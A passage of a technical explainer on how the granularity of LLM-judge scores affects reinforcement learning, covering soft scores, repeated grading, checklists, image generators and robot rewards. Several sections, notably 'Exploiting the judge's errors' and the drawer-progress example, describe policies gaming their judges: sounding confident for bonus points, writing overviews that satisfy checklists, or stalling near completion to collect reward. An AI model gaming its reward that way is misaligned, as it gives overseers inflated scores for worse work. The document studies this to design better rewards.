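|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, score only | 17% → 20% | 84.0% → 81.7% | 88.0% → 86.7% |
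| GPT-4o, after explanation | 13% → 9% | 85.1% → 86.1% | 87.4% → 87.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, score only | 35% → 24% | 72.2% → 72.0% | 79.3% → 79.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after explanation | 27% → 18% | 69.6% → 73.4% | 72.7% → 75.9% |

When the models gave no explanation, going from 9 levels to 99 left the accuracy of soft scores the same or slightly lower, and GPT-4o's hard scores tied more often. The extra levels helped Llama when it wrote an explanation first, but its best result on 99 levels, 79.3%, only equalled what it had achieved on 9.

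The ties probably persist because the scores tend to be round numbers. On MT-Bench, after an explanation, GPT-4o gave a multiple of five an average probability of 0.036 and a number one step away only 0.002. Its probabilities on the long scale therefore form separate peaks. When the heights of these peaks change slightly, the hard score can jump from one peak to another, say from 85 to 90, while the soft score moves smoothly between them.

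A developer who needs whole numbers can round the soft score. When GPT-4o judged on a 99-level scale without giving an explanation, using the rounded score cut ties from 20% to 3%. Its accuracy was 86.5%, almost the same as that of the unrounded score.

The 99-level scale also made the probabilities harder to collect. OpenAI's interface returned only the 20 most probable tokens, which covered about 88% to 90% of the probability when the model gave no explanation. The missing probability may account for some of GPT-4o's lost accuracy.

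### Why an explanation narrows the probabilities

When a judge writes an explanation first, the probabilities for its score depend on what the explanation says. In the train-booking example, attempt C's calendar entry is off by ten minutes. Suppose half of the judge's explanations mention the error and are almost certainly followed by a 3, while the other half omit it and are almost certainly followed by a 5. After any one explanation, the soft score is close to 3 or close to 5, because the judge's uncertainty was over which explanation it would write, and that is settled before it gives the score.

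A judge that gives its score without explaining it first might divide its probability between 3 and 5, for a soft score near 4. In tests by Wang, Zhang and Choi on a 1–9 scale, explaining first reduced the average standard deviation of the judge's score distribution from 0.8 to 0.3 points for GPT-4o and from 0.8 to 0.5 for Llama.

Removing the explanation raised soft-score accuracy on RewardBench by 6.5 points on average and hard-score accuracy by 1.4. Most of the gain came from the three small judges. GPT-4o's soft-score accuracy rose only 0.6 points and its hard-score accuracy fell, so the choice mattered little for a capable judge in this test. The researchers tried only one prompt for separate scoring with an explanation, and it asked for a short explanation, so the result may not extend to judges that work through a hard problem at length.

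*TrustJudge* includes one judge trained to reason, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. This judge's hard scores conflicted with its direct comparisons on 58.8% of pairs, compared with 29.7% for the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B. Soft scores on the longer scale lowered these rates to 49.3% and 23.8%. *TrustJudge* suggests that training on mathematics had damaged the model's ability to judge. A small model from early 2025 is a poor guide to current strong reasoning models, but the result shows that soft scores can still help after long reasoning.

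### Grading the same attempt several times

Repeated grading can recover the uncertainty lost in a single explanation. If the judge grades attempt C many times and writes a new explanation each time, the average score approaches 4. The judge has to run at a temperature above zero, because otherwise it will give nearly the same response every time.

When a judge writes only a score, the average of many grades sampled at a temperature of 1 approaches the soft score, which can be calculated faster from the probabilities. Repetition is therefore most useful when the judge also writes an explanation or when the developer can't see its probabilities.

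With pass/fail grades, the reward is the share of passes, so m gradings allow m + 1 different rewards. If the judge passes an attempt with probability p, the random variance of that share is:

variance = p(1 − p) / m

Doubling the number of gradings halves the variance, but halving the standard deviation takes four times as many gradings. The next table compares two attempts that the judge passes 70% and 80% of the time. The last column gives the approximate chance that the 80% attempt gets the higher reward, counting ties as half.

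| Gradings per attempt | Possible rewards | Correct order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 55% |
| 8 | 9 | 68% |
| 32 | 33 | 82% |
| 100 | 101 | 95% |

Grading an attempt pass/fail a hundred times and using the share of passes as the reward allows 101 possible values, as many as a 0–100 scale. But that share still has a standard deviation of 4 to 5 percentage points, so it can reliably distinguish far fewer than 101 levels. Repeated grading also can't separate two attempts that the judge passes every time, even if one is better.

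Before averaging, a scale with more levels has an advantage. But in the comparison by Stureborg and colleagues, averaging ten grades was enough to move GPT-4's 1–5 scale from last place to first.

Averaging also helps with the nearly tied groups that cause trouble in training. In the earlier example, quality had a standard deviation of 1 point and the judge's noise had one of 2 points. Averaging four gradings per attempt would raise the signal-to-noise ratio from 0.25 to 1, if all the noise is random.

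#### Adding up the scores

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (DeepSeek, 2025) describes a general-purpose reward model that grades the same answers repeatedly. In each grading, the model writes its own principles for judging the answers, then a critique, then scores that usually run from 1 to 10. DeepSeek samples this process k times and adds up each answer's scores, which makes the reward's range k times as wide. With 32 samples, as in one set of DeepSeek's results, the total runs from 32 to 320 and can take 289 values.

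Group normalisation cancels the wider range, but the policy still gains smaller steps and less random error. Each sample also includes a new set of principles, so the total can reflect considerations that a single critique would leave out.

Some samples contain biased or poor critiques, so DeepSeek trained a second, "meta" reward model to predict whether the principles and critique in a sample are correct, and used its ratings to guide the vote. This can remove errors that plain averaging would keep, as long as the second model doesn't make the same mistakes.

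### Errors that averaging keeps

Repetition removes only the part of the error that changes from one grading to the next. *JudgeMoE* gives the formula for an average of m judges whose errors are equally large, with variance σ², and have a correlation of ρ with one another:

error variance of the average = σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / m)

The variance never falls below σ²ρ, however many judges the developer adds. Across six small judges from several companies, the average correlation between errors was 0.78. Averaging all six would leave 81% of one judge's error variance, and averaging an unlimited number of similar judges would leave 78%. Three of the judges had a lower average correlation of 0.71, so averaging only those three would leave 80%, slightly less than averaging all six. Noise in the human ratings inflates these correlations, because every judge's error is measured against the same rating.

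The formula also applies to one judge grading repeatedly, where ρ is the share of its error variance that recurs each time. If that share is 60%, averaging eight gradings leaves 65% of the error variance, and averaging a hundred leaves just over 60%.

In *G-EVAL*, GPT-4 graded each text 20 times and still gave summaries written by GPT-3.5 higher average scores than summaries written by people, even when human raters had preferred the human summary. The paper warns that a model trained on such scores could come to fit the judge's criteria instead of people's. Finer scores don't prevent this, because they would reward even smaller steps in the direction the judge favours.

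The compute needed for repeated grading grows in proportion to the number of gradings. With a group of eight attempts, grading each attempt 32 times requires 256 critiques per task in every training step. Soft scores without an explanation require eight gradings, each of which can be as short as one token.

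## Training text and image generators on different reward scales

Grading an attempt 32 times gives it a finer score, but this helps a developer only if the policy trained on that score does better on a test that the judge doesn't mark. A developer can check this directly by training the same policy twice and changing only the form of the score. *RubricRL* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison with a text-to-image model.

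### Pass/fail and continuous scores for images

The judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, wrote ten criteria for each text prompt, covering things such as the number of objects, their colours and the spelling of any lettering. For every image, it then scored each criterion 1 if the image fully satisfied it and 0 otherwise. The reward was the share of criteria satisfied, so it could take eleven values. In another run with the same setup, the judge gave each criterion a continuous score instead.

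The policy, built on the 3.8-billion-parameter language model Phi-3, generated 16 images per prompt. The researchers kept four for the GRPO update: some with the highest rewards and a random selection of the others. They tested the policies on GenEval, which uses an object detector to check whether an image contains the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. The policy trained with pass/fail rewards scored 84.68%, and the one trained with continuous rewards scored 81.70%.

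| GenEval categories | Before training | Pass/fail | Continuous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting and colours | 69.1% | 77.7% | 74.4% |
| One object, two objects, position, matching colours to objects | 79.8% | 88.2% | 85.4% |
| All six | 76.2% | 84.7% | 81.7% |

Continuous scores kept about two-thirds of the improvement, and the loss was about three points in both groups of categories. With pass/fail scores, the policy improved most at matching colours to objects (from 58.5% to 76.5%) and at counting (from 45.6% to 61.3%).

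These are single runs, so some of the gap could be luck. Feng and colleagues also tried ten other pass/fail runs, varying how many images they generated or kept, how they selected them, or how they normalised the rewards. Those runs scored between 82.9% and 84.4%, averaging 83.4%. All ten beat the continuous run, which is fairly good evidence that the difference is real. But the 84.68% is the best of eleven pass/fail results, so the true loss from using continuous scores is probably nearer two points than three.

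The researchers trained the same policy on six other rewards, and the best reached 80.9%. Their own method leads by 3.8 points with pass/fail scores, but by only 0.8 points with continuous scores.

Ties can't have hurt the pass/fail reward much. If each image has an independent 85% chance of satisfying each of the ten criteria, four random images all get the same reward only about 2% of the time. Discarding tied prompts, as DAPO does, didn't improve the policy, which scored 83.3% with that filter and 83.5% with no selection.

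Continuous scores therefore had few ties to break, and they may have added noise. If four images all satisfy all ten criteria, their pass/fail scores are equal. With continuous scores, the judge might give one image 0.90 on a criterion and another 0.95 for no good reason, and GRPO's division would enlarge the difference, as it does in any nearly tied group.

GenEval also suits pass/fail scoring. If a prompt asks for four zebras, an image with three fails both GenEval and a pass/fail criterion, but a continuous score might give it partial credit. A finer score can distinguish more levels of qualities that vary by degree, such as realism or composition, but GenEval doesn't measure those.

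### One 1–10 scale, different information

In the usual form of reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model compares pairs of outputs, and its choices train a separate reward model that scores the policy's outputs. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) introduced direct-RLAIF, in which the language model rates each output from 1 to 10 and the rating becomes the reward. Direct-RLAIF worked better than the usual form, but it both replaced comparisons with ratings and removed the reward model, so the result can't show whether ten is a good number of levels.

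Gunjal and colleagues compared several ways of producing a 1–10 score. In one set of runs, they used HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with marking criteria written by doctors, training on about 3,500 prompts and testing on 1,000 others. The judge was always given the prompt and the response. The table shows what else it was given and how well the trained policy performed.

| Also shown to the judge | HealthBench score |
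|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| Criteria a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Criteria a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Criteria people wrote | 34.8% |

All five policies learned from whole-number scores between 1 and 10, so granularity doesn't explain the 12-point spread. Differences in effective resolution may explain some of it. In a separate test, judges of every size were better at scoring a good medical answer above a deliberately worsened copy when they could see the criteria, and the smallest judges improved most. The criteria probably made the same ten scores more informative.

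A weighted checklist can allow more distinct rewards than a 1–10 scale. With the weights Gunjal and colleagues chose, a checklist with two essential, three important and one optional criterion, plus one "pitfall" to avoid, allows 34. Yet in their main experiments, a single 1–10 score based on the same criteria gave the best results overall. The extra levels may not explain the difference, because the methods also combined the criteria differently. The checklist combined a separate verdict on each criterion using fixed, hand-set weights, which the researchers describe as brittle, whereas the 1–10 judge considered all the criteria together and decided how much each one mattered.

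Gunjal and colleagues also tried using the same four generic pass/fail criteria, such as whether the response is concise, on every prompt. This reward can take only five values, and it did worse than criteria written for each prompt. They attribute the worse result to generic criteria missing what a particular question requires. Four well-chosen criteria might have done much better with the same five values.

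Some of the HealthBench gains may come from the policy learning what GPT-4o-mini scores highly, since that model graded both the training attempts and the final answers. GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, doesn't have this problem. Adding criteria to the 1–10 judge improved the policy on GPQA Diamond by up to 7% relative to the plain 1–10 score, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench. The smaller gain doesn't prove that the HealthBench policy exploited its judge, because the two tests measure different skills and the researchers trained a separate policy for each.

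Results from different judges give some idea of how much single runs vary. With criteria, policies trained with Qwen judges of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters scored 26.7%, 25.0% and 26.2% on a medical test. Without criteria, they scored 22.0%, 24.9% and 25.4%. It would be surprising if the smallest judge, given criteria, really produced better policies than the larger ones, so differences of a point or two between runs like these probably mean little.

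### Many 0–100 scores per answer

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used much finer scores. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model judged each answer from 0 to 100 on every item of a checklist written for the prompt. The researchers averaged 25 scores for each item, then combined the item scores, weighted by importance. When a short program could check an item, such as whether a sentence contains the word "dense", the program's result of 0 or 100 counted for half of that item's score.

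The study trained its policy, a 7-billion-parameter model, with direct preference optimisation rather than group-relative training. The policy wrote two answers to each prompt and learned to prefer the one with the higher score, so the size of the gap between the scores had no direct effect on the update. It did affect which pairs were used for training, because the researchers kept only the 40% that differed most on at least one checklist item. Unlike DAPO's filter, this removes near-ties as well as exact ties.

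For comparison, they trained one policy on scores from the same judge without a checklist, again averaging 25 scores from 0 to 100. They trained another on the average of four ratings from 1 to 5 for instruction following, helpfulness, truthfulness and honesty. The first three benchmarks in the table test how well a model follows detailed instructions. The last two measure its win rate in general chat.

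| Benchmark | Before training | 1–5, four qualities | 0–100, no checklist | 0–100, checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 77.3 | 74.6 | 75.2 | 78.6 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 80.0 | 76.1 | 84.1 |
| FollowBench | 82.6 | 80.8 | 81.5 | 84.4 |
| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 52.8 | 51.0 | 54.6 |
| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 33.7 | 28.8 | 36.2 |

If all scores are whole numbers, an average of 25 scores from 0 to 100 can take 2,501 values, whereas an average of four ratings from 1 to 5 can take only 17. Training on the 0–100 score without a checklist made the policy worse on all five benchmarks, though only slightly on Arena-Hard. That policy did better than the one trained on 1–5 ratings on two benchmarks and worse on three. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of range, because the 1–5 ratings also took four named qualities into account and the training settings differed slightly, but it does show that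 the additional values didn't guarantee a better reward.

One example in the paper shows how a 0–100 score can saturate. The prompt asked for a Spanish translation of a short greeting. Without a checklist, the judge gave an average of 100 to both a correct translation and a jumble of Spanish, English and Chinese fragments. An average of 100 requires all 25 scores to be 100, so further averaging could not have separated the two answers. When the judge scored checklist items such as accuracy instead, the correct translation averaged 95.2 and the jumble averaged 0. On another prompt, the judge caught a similar problem without a checklist, giving a garbled answer 0 and a fluent one 100.

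#### Fewer gradings

Grading every item 25 times took about four days on eight H100 processors. Viswanathan and colleagues repeated the training with 3, 5 and 10 scores per item. The number of scores made little difference on IFEval and InFoBench. On FollowBench, the gains were less consistent with fewer than 25 scores, and the policy got worse at following constraints on an answer's content or on the situation it describes.

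Averaging would predict roughly this result. If the random noise in a single score has a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard deviation falls to 5.8 for the average of three scores and 2.0 for the average of 25. An error of six points rarely changes which of two answers wins when one clearly breaks a formatting rule, but it does so more often when the answers are close or the requirement is vague.

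#### Adding pass/fail programs

The programs give only 0 or 100, so removing them shows what the judge's fine scores achieve alone. On FollowBench, the share of answers that satisfied every constraint rose from 71.4% before training to 73.8% with the judge alone, 73.6% with the programs alone and 75.3% with both. But when the researchers started from a version of the policy that hadn't yet been trained to follow instructions, it scored 55.3% without the programs and 51.7% with them. The programs can also check only some kinds of item, so these runs don't show whether exact verdicts are better than fine scores.

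Training on the checklist in this study improved results on all five benchmarks. Training on Skywork, a reward model that gives a single score, lowered the result on IFEval but raised the AlpacaEval win rate to 44.8%, compared with 36.2% for the checklist. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of marking criteria for language models, therefore overstates the finding when it cites this study as evidence that checklists consistently outperform single-score reward models.

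### Exploiting the judge's errors

A policy exploits a judge when it gets higher scores without producing better outputs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, warns that a judge's bias or overconfidence can distort what a policy is trained to do. A policy can exploit a consistent error, unlike random noise, and the form of the score affects when it can do so.

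Suppose a judge's scores have random noise with a standard deviation of 2 points on a 0–100 scale, and the judge always adds 1 point for a confident tone. If scores are converted to the range 0 to 1, that bonus adds 0.01 to the reward for every confident attempt. If the developer instead uses a pass mark of 70, with a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, the effect depends on how close the attempt is to the mark. An attempt that deserves 60 gains almost nothing, because it almost always fails either way. For an attempt that deserves 69.5, the bonus raises the chance of passing from 40% to 60%, which adds 0.20 to the average reward.

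If attempts are spread evenly across the scale, the bonus is worth about 0.01 on average in both formats. Pass/fail scoring therefore keeps the incentive to sound confident but concentrates it on borderline attempts, where a real improvement of one point is also worth 0.20.

The formats differ more once the policy has become good at a task. If every attempt deserves at least 80, all of them pass on the pass/fail scale, and the policy stops learning from that task, so it also stops learning the judge's bias. On the 0–100 scale, confident attempts still score a point higher on average. When the attempts are otherwise equally good, their scores differ only by that point and noise, and group normalisation enlarges both. A fine scale can therefore keep rewarding a bias after there is nothing useful left to learn, unless the judge's scores have saturated at 100.

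In the image results, the policy trained on continuous scores did worse on a test that the judge didn't score, which is equally consistent with the policy exploiting the judge and with plain noise. Training curves could help distinguish the two, because exploitation would keep the judge's scores rising while GenEval accuracy stalled or fell, whereas noise would slow the rise of both. StepFun dropped partial credit partly so that its agent couldn't get half marks for poor work, which also suggests exploitation, but there is no comparison run.

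There is also evidence that coarse scores are easy to exploit. In the Spanish example, the program that checked the answers gave full marks to both the correct translation and the jumbled text, because the property it tested did not distinguish them. A policy trained only on that pass/fail verdict could earn the maximum reward with nonsense. The judge's 0–100 score for the checklist items exposed the problem.

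Viswanathan and colleagues found a different kind of exploitation in their first experiments. Their policy sometimes wrote a high-level overview instead of an answer, because the overview appeared to satisfy the checklist. To fix this, they added an item to every checklist rather than shortening the scale. The new item was whether the response addressed the request directly, without off-topic material, and in a suitable style.

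#### A pass/fail run with a second judge

Rao and Callison-Burch trained a 4-billion-parameter model on instructions with about seven pass/fail criteria each. They generated eight answers per prompt, and Gemini 3 Flash judged whether each answer met the criteria. The average reward rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then declined in the fourth and fifth.

On 81 prompts not used in training, the best of ten checkpoints raised the average score from 0.756 to 0.795. The share of answers that satisfied every criterion rose from 26% to 37%. As more answers reach the maximum score, answers in the same group are more likely to tie, so this reward may become less useful even though it can take several values.

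The researchers then had the original and trained models write new answers, which a different judge, GPT-5.4-mini, graded. The improvement was 0.023 instead of 0.039. Some of the difference may come from training that fitted Gemini's grading in ways GPT-5.4-mini doesn't reward. Choosing the best of ten checkpoints also inflates the larger figure, and with only 81 prompts, the smaller one could be due to chance. On IFEval, which needs no judge, results stayed the same or improved for eight of nine kinds of instruction, but the overall gain wasn't statistically significant.

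#### Weak judges

Feng and colleagues repeated their pass/fail training with weaker judges. GenEval accuracy was 79.1% with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, 79.6% with a 7-billion one and 81.2% with a 32-billion one, compared with 84.7% with o4-mini. The choice of judge changed accuracy by up to 5.6 points, almost twice the gap between pass/fail and continuous scores. With the smallest judge, the policy's counting didn't improve.

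Even o4-mini could give a weak policy misleading rewards. When Feng and colleagues trained a much smaller image generator, its overall accuracy rose from 52.4% to 60.1%, but its counting accuracy slipped from 25.0% to 24.7%. They found that o4-mini often miscounted objects in poor images with tangled bicycles or overlapping zebras. It still scored each counting criterion as a clear 0 or 1, and some of those scores were wrong.

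## Training agents in games, robotics and software on rated behaviour

A judge grades an essay or a picture once it is finished, but a robot or a web agent may take hundreds of steps before there is anything to grade, and early in training most of its attempts fail. The developer therefore has to decide when the judge should grade and whether unfinished work should receive any reward, as well as which scale to use.

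### One drawer on three scales

Suppose a robot has to close a drawer that starts 20 cm open, and a judge grades the final state of each attempt from a video. The five levels in the table follow the rubric in *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026), where 1 means no relevant change, 2 a small change, 3 good progress with a major requirement unmet, 4 a single minor requirement unmet, and 5 complete success.

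| Stage of training | Attempt | Pass/fail | Five levels | Percentage closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | A: waves its arm in the air | fail | 1 | 0% |
| Early | B: pushes the drawer 1 cm | fail | 2 | 5% |
| Early | C: pushes it 3 cm | fail | 2 | 15% |
| Early | D: pushes it 10 cm | fail | 3 | 50% |
| Late | E: leaves it 2 cm open | fail | 4 | 90% |
| Late | F: leaves it 4 mm open | fail | 4 | 98% |
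| Late | G: closes it | pass | 5 | 100% |
| Late | H: closes it after two clumsy misses | pass | 5 | 100% |

Each stage has four attempts, which make six pairs. Early in training, pass/fail grades separate none of the pairs, the five levels separate five, and percentages separate all six. Late in training, pass/fail grades and the five levels separate the same four pairs, and percentages separate five. The five levels therefore help most at the start. No scale separates attempts G and H, because all three measure only the final state.

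These counts assume a judge that makes no errors. If its percentages had random noise with a standard deviation of 5 points, it would put C above B 92% of the time and F above E 87% of the time. Real judges can make much larger mistakes. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues tested Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model trained on robotics data. It gave 5 out of 5 to a failed attempt to open a drawer and 2 out of 5 to a successful one. When asked to describe the failed attempt, the model wrote that the gripper had closed around the handle and pulled.

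### Grading whole attempts

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues also compared the three kinds of scale in training. They trained Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model, to predict a reward from a video of a simulated robot, using the simulator's records as labels. The reward was success (0 or 1), continuous progress from 0 to 1, or progress sorted into five bins and scored from 1 to 5. They then used each version to fine-tune a robot policy on three simulated manipulation tasks from Robomimic, with three runs per version.

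The policies trained on either progress reward, five-bin or continuous, improved almost as fast as one trained on the simulator's true success signal. The policy trained on predicted success did much worse. Five bins worked about as well as continuous progress, and the researchers chose five for their dataset because people can label them more consistently.

The true success signal was also pass/fail, so coarse rewards alone can't explain the poor result. The difficulty was in predicting success from video. One possible reason is that mistaking a near miss for a success changes a pass/fail reward by its whole range, but a five-level reward by only a quarter of its range. The policies had already learned from demonstrations, so they probably succeeded often enough to earn some pass/fail rewards from the start. A policy that never succeeds would need partial credit more.

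The researchers then trained a real robot arm on two tasks. A person gave pass/fail rewards, while two models graded from 1 to 5. One was RoboReward 8B, which the researchers had trained on 45,000 graded robot videos.

| Source of reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Person, pass/fail | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B, 1–5 | 50% | 80% |
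| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, 1–5 | 10% | 45% |

Each success rate comes from 20 trials, so the gaps between the person and RoboReward could be due to chance. The gap between the two models is larger, although both used the same five levels. On 2,831 videos with human-checked grades, RoboReward's grades were off by 0.67 levels on average and Gemini's by 0.91. With errors that large, a percentage scale would offer many more scores than either model could use reliably.

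RoboReward did badly when Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, used it to train policies in MetaWorld, another set of simulated robot tasks. On two of the tasks, they tried its raw 1–5 grades, the same grades mapped to 0–1, and a pass/fail version that counted 4 and 5 as success. None of the three led to consistent success. The versions differed only in scale, and none could correct the judge's mistakes. The researchers suspect that a judge trained on videos of real robots transfers poorly to simulated ones.

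Training with two other judges had some success. One gave pass/fail grades, and the other gave a percentage after seeing a demonstration. Policies trained with the true reward peaked at a success rate of about 60% to 80%, and those trained with either judge did far worse. The two judges used models of different sizes as well as different rating scales, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the scale.

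#### False passes when success is rare

A judge that seems fairly accurate can give most of its rewards to failures if the policy rarely succeeds. Gumbsch and colleagues tested their pass/fail judge on clips from demonstrations of a robot putting a can in a container. It recognised every success but passed 26% of the clips that ended before the task was complete. If a policy succeeds in 5% of its attempts and the judge errs at the same rates, only 17% of the rewards go to successes.

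The researchers had a second model rewrite the judge's instructions until the judge made fewer false passes on three demonstrations. The final version required the can to be fully inside the container and the gripper to have let go. False passes on the clips fell to zero, though the judge now missed 31% of real successes. Policies trained with the rewritten instructions succeeded more often. Missed successes delay learning, but they don't teach the policy to do the wrong thing as false passes do.

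### Grading single moments

Grading every step gives the policy feedback sooner, but it also gives the judge more chances to be wrong. If a judge wrongly passes 1% of the steps where the task is unfinished, and its errors are independent, it will make at least one in about half of 70-step attempts. When Gumbsch and colleagues had their original judge grade every step of a nut-assembly task, the policy collected more and more reward without ever completing the task.

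The bottom of the scale matters more when the judge grades every step. Suppose a robot gets a grade from 1 to 5 at each step, and the attempt ends when it shuts a drawer. Even a robot that does nothing useful gets 1 per step, so it can increase its total reward by taking longer. Mapping the lowest grade to 0 removes the reward for useless steps. Group normalisation would cancel this extra point if each attempt got a single grade, but it doesn't when every step is graded, because longer attempts collect the point more times.

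Long tasks also produce too many moments for a language model to grade them all. In *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*, Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024) trained agents for two billion steps in NetHack, a dungeon game that describes events in short text messages. Their judge, Llama 3.1 8B, could label only about 0.04% of what the agents saw, so a smaller network learned to imitate its labels and supplied rewards for the rest. Kwon and colleagues could ask the model directly because their small games needed few yes/no judgments.

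In one version, the judge labelled each message as helpful or unhelpful, and the reward was 1 or 0. In the other, it chose the better of two messages, and a network turned those choices into a continuous reward. The researchers tested both versions on raising the game score and on three exploration tasks, with five runs each. They found no significant gain from the continuous reward.

With yes/no labels, finding a few pieces of gold earns the same reward as finding hundreds. That may not have mattered because the tasks take place early in the game, where agents see few different messages. The researchers expect finer rewards to help more in settings with greater variety. The two versions also asked the judge different questions and gave its reward different weights, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of levels.

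### From two to eight rating classes

In rating-based reinforcement learning, the ratings are training labels for a reward network, and the policy learns from the network's output. The reward can therefore be continuous even if raters only choose between "bad" and "good". In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, White, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced a version in which people rate short video clips of an agent's behaviour.

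The network predicts a reward for each moment. The method adds up the rewards in a clip and maps the total to a value R between 0 and 1. It then calculates how likely a person is to put the clip in class i:

probability of class i ∝ exp(−k × (R − lower edge of class i) × (R − upper edge of class i))

If R lies between a class's two edges, the exponent is positive, so that class is the most likely. The constant k reflects how noisy the ratings are. The edges move so that the network puts as many clips in each class as the rater did. If the rater calls 90% of clips "bad", the lowest 90% of predicted totals count as "bad". The developer doesn't have to decide in advance how many points better "good" is than "bad".

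Training raises the probability of the class that the rater chose. *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (2025) argues that this ignores the order of the classes, and tries to predict the rating as a number instead. The criticism is only partly right, because in White and colleagues' formula a class becomes less likely as R moves further from it.

White and colleagues tried every number of rating classes from two to eight on a simulated running cheetah. They did three training runs for each number, and one of the researchers gave the ratings. Three to seven classes worked better than two or eight. They suggest that people find it hard to give each of eight classes a clear meaning and apply it consistently.

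A scale can have too many levels, or badly placed ones, even when the rater is perfectly consistent. In their simulated ratings, a program assigned classes from the agent's true reward, so the ratings contained no human inconsistency. More classes helped a walking robot but hurt a four-legged one. The program had split the possible reward range into equal parts, which may not have suited the clips that the four-legged robot produced.

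#### Ratings from a vision-language model

In *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models*, Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025) replaced the human rater with Gemini 1.5 Pro. They tried two, three and four rating classes on two simulated MetaWorld tasks, with three runs each. Two classes worked best for sweeping a puck into a hole, and three worked best for opening a drawer. Four did worse on both tasks.

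Luu and colleagues point out that a puck is either in the hole or not, whereas a drawer can be partly open. They attribute the four-class result to ambiguous and inconsistent ratings. The classes on these tasks had names such as "bad", "average" and "good" but no descriptions, and the researchers expect that careful descriptions would help. Such descriptions could be one reason why five levels worked in *RoboReward*, though its judge had also trained on labels for those levels.

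Ratings also did better than a bare success signal in a test with a real robot. After training on 50 demonstrations of opening a drawer, the robot succeeded 23% of the time when it only imitated them, 37% with a reward for the final step only, and 60% with a reward network trained on Gemini's ratings. The ratings also covered earlier steps, so this gain can't be credited to the number of classes.

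### When nearly every rating is the same

Early in training, almost everything an agent does is bad. If 95% of the ratings are "bad", a reward network can match 95% of them by always predicting "bad", but the policy can't learn from a constant prediction. Small training batches make this worse. If one rating in a thousand is "good", a random batch of 512 has a 60% chance of containing no "good" examples, and the method can't use such a batch to set the boundary of that class. Adding levels can make the rare classes even rarer.

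Luu and colleagues tested two remedies for this imbalance, drawing examples from every class for each batch and giving rare classes more weight. They also replaced the usual cross-entropy loss with mean absolute error, which gives a few wrong ratings less influence. Under cross-entropy, a rating to which the network gives a probability of 1% has a loss of 4.6, almost seven times that of a rating to which it gives 50%. Under mean absolute error, the loss is only twice as large.

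Removing either the balancing or the new loss made the policies worse. The new loss helped most, which suggests that wrong ratings were at least as big a problem as rare ones. Label smoothing, a common alternative that mixes a little of every class into each label, didn't help on the drawer task.

Collections of robot videos often have the opposite imbalance, with mostly successful demonstrations. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues created failures from these videos by pairing them with different instructions. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failure when the instruction was to put it on a shelf. They also cut videos short, so that the task was only partly complete. The table gives the average error, in levels, for their smaller, 4-billion-parameter model. RoboArena is the part of the test set with naturally occurring failures.

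| Training | All test videos | RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.03 | 0.93 |
| Videos as collected | 1.45 | 0.80 |
| With changed instructions | 1.08 | 0.81 |
| With changed instructions and shortened videos | 0.85 | 0.81 |

Training on the videos as collected made the model worse overall than no training. Both remedies reduced the error, but neither improved the result on RoboArena. The other test videos include the same kinds of changed instructions and shortened clips as the remedies, so some of the gain may come from training on examples similar to the test.

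### Percentages, and the reward for nearly finishing

A judge can also estimate progress throughout a video. *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (2024) prompts a model for a completion percentage from 0 to 100 for every frame, and shuffles the frames so that the model can't just count upwards. *ROVER* (2025) reports correlations near or above 0.5 with true progress in most groups of tasks, but these are for videos of near-expert behaviour. In many robot videos, progress rises most of the time. In a benchmark from *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), only 1,702 of 17,381 changes in progress were decreases, so a judge that always guessed "rising" would be right 90% of the time.

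*SOLE-R1* (2026), which studies progress estimates as a robot's only reward, includes a prompt telling the judge that progress can fall and to give a conservative figure when unsure. *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets a threshold of 1% for a meaningful change. Percentages don't require a 101-point scale, as one judge in the robotics benchmark chooses among 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% complete, and its soft score gives the progress estimate.

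The developer then has to turn progress into reward. Suppose the drawer is 90% closed, closing it ends the attempt, and the discount factor γ is 0.97, so each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 3%. The table compares three rules.

| Reward for each step | Waiting | Closing the drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Current progress | +0.90 | +1.00 |
| Change in progress | 0 | +0.10 |
| Discounted change in progress, plus 1 for success | −0.027 | +0.10 |

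Under the first rule, the robot gets more reward for waiting two steps than for finishing, so it learns to hold the drawer almost shut. *Fiatlux* (2026), a benchmark in which a humanoid robot climbs a ladder and changes a light bulb, avoids this by rewarding changes in progress. It also gives each completion bonus only once, because a bonus at every step would reward the robot for standing beside a bulb it had already fitted.

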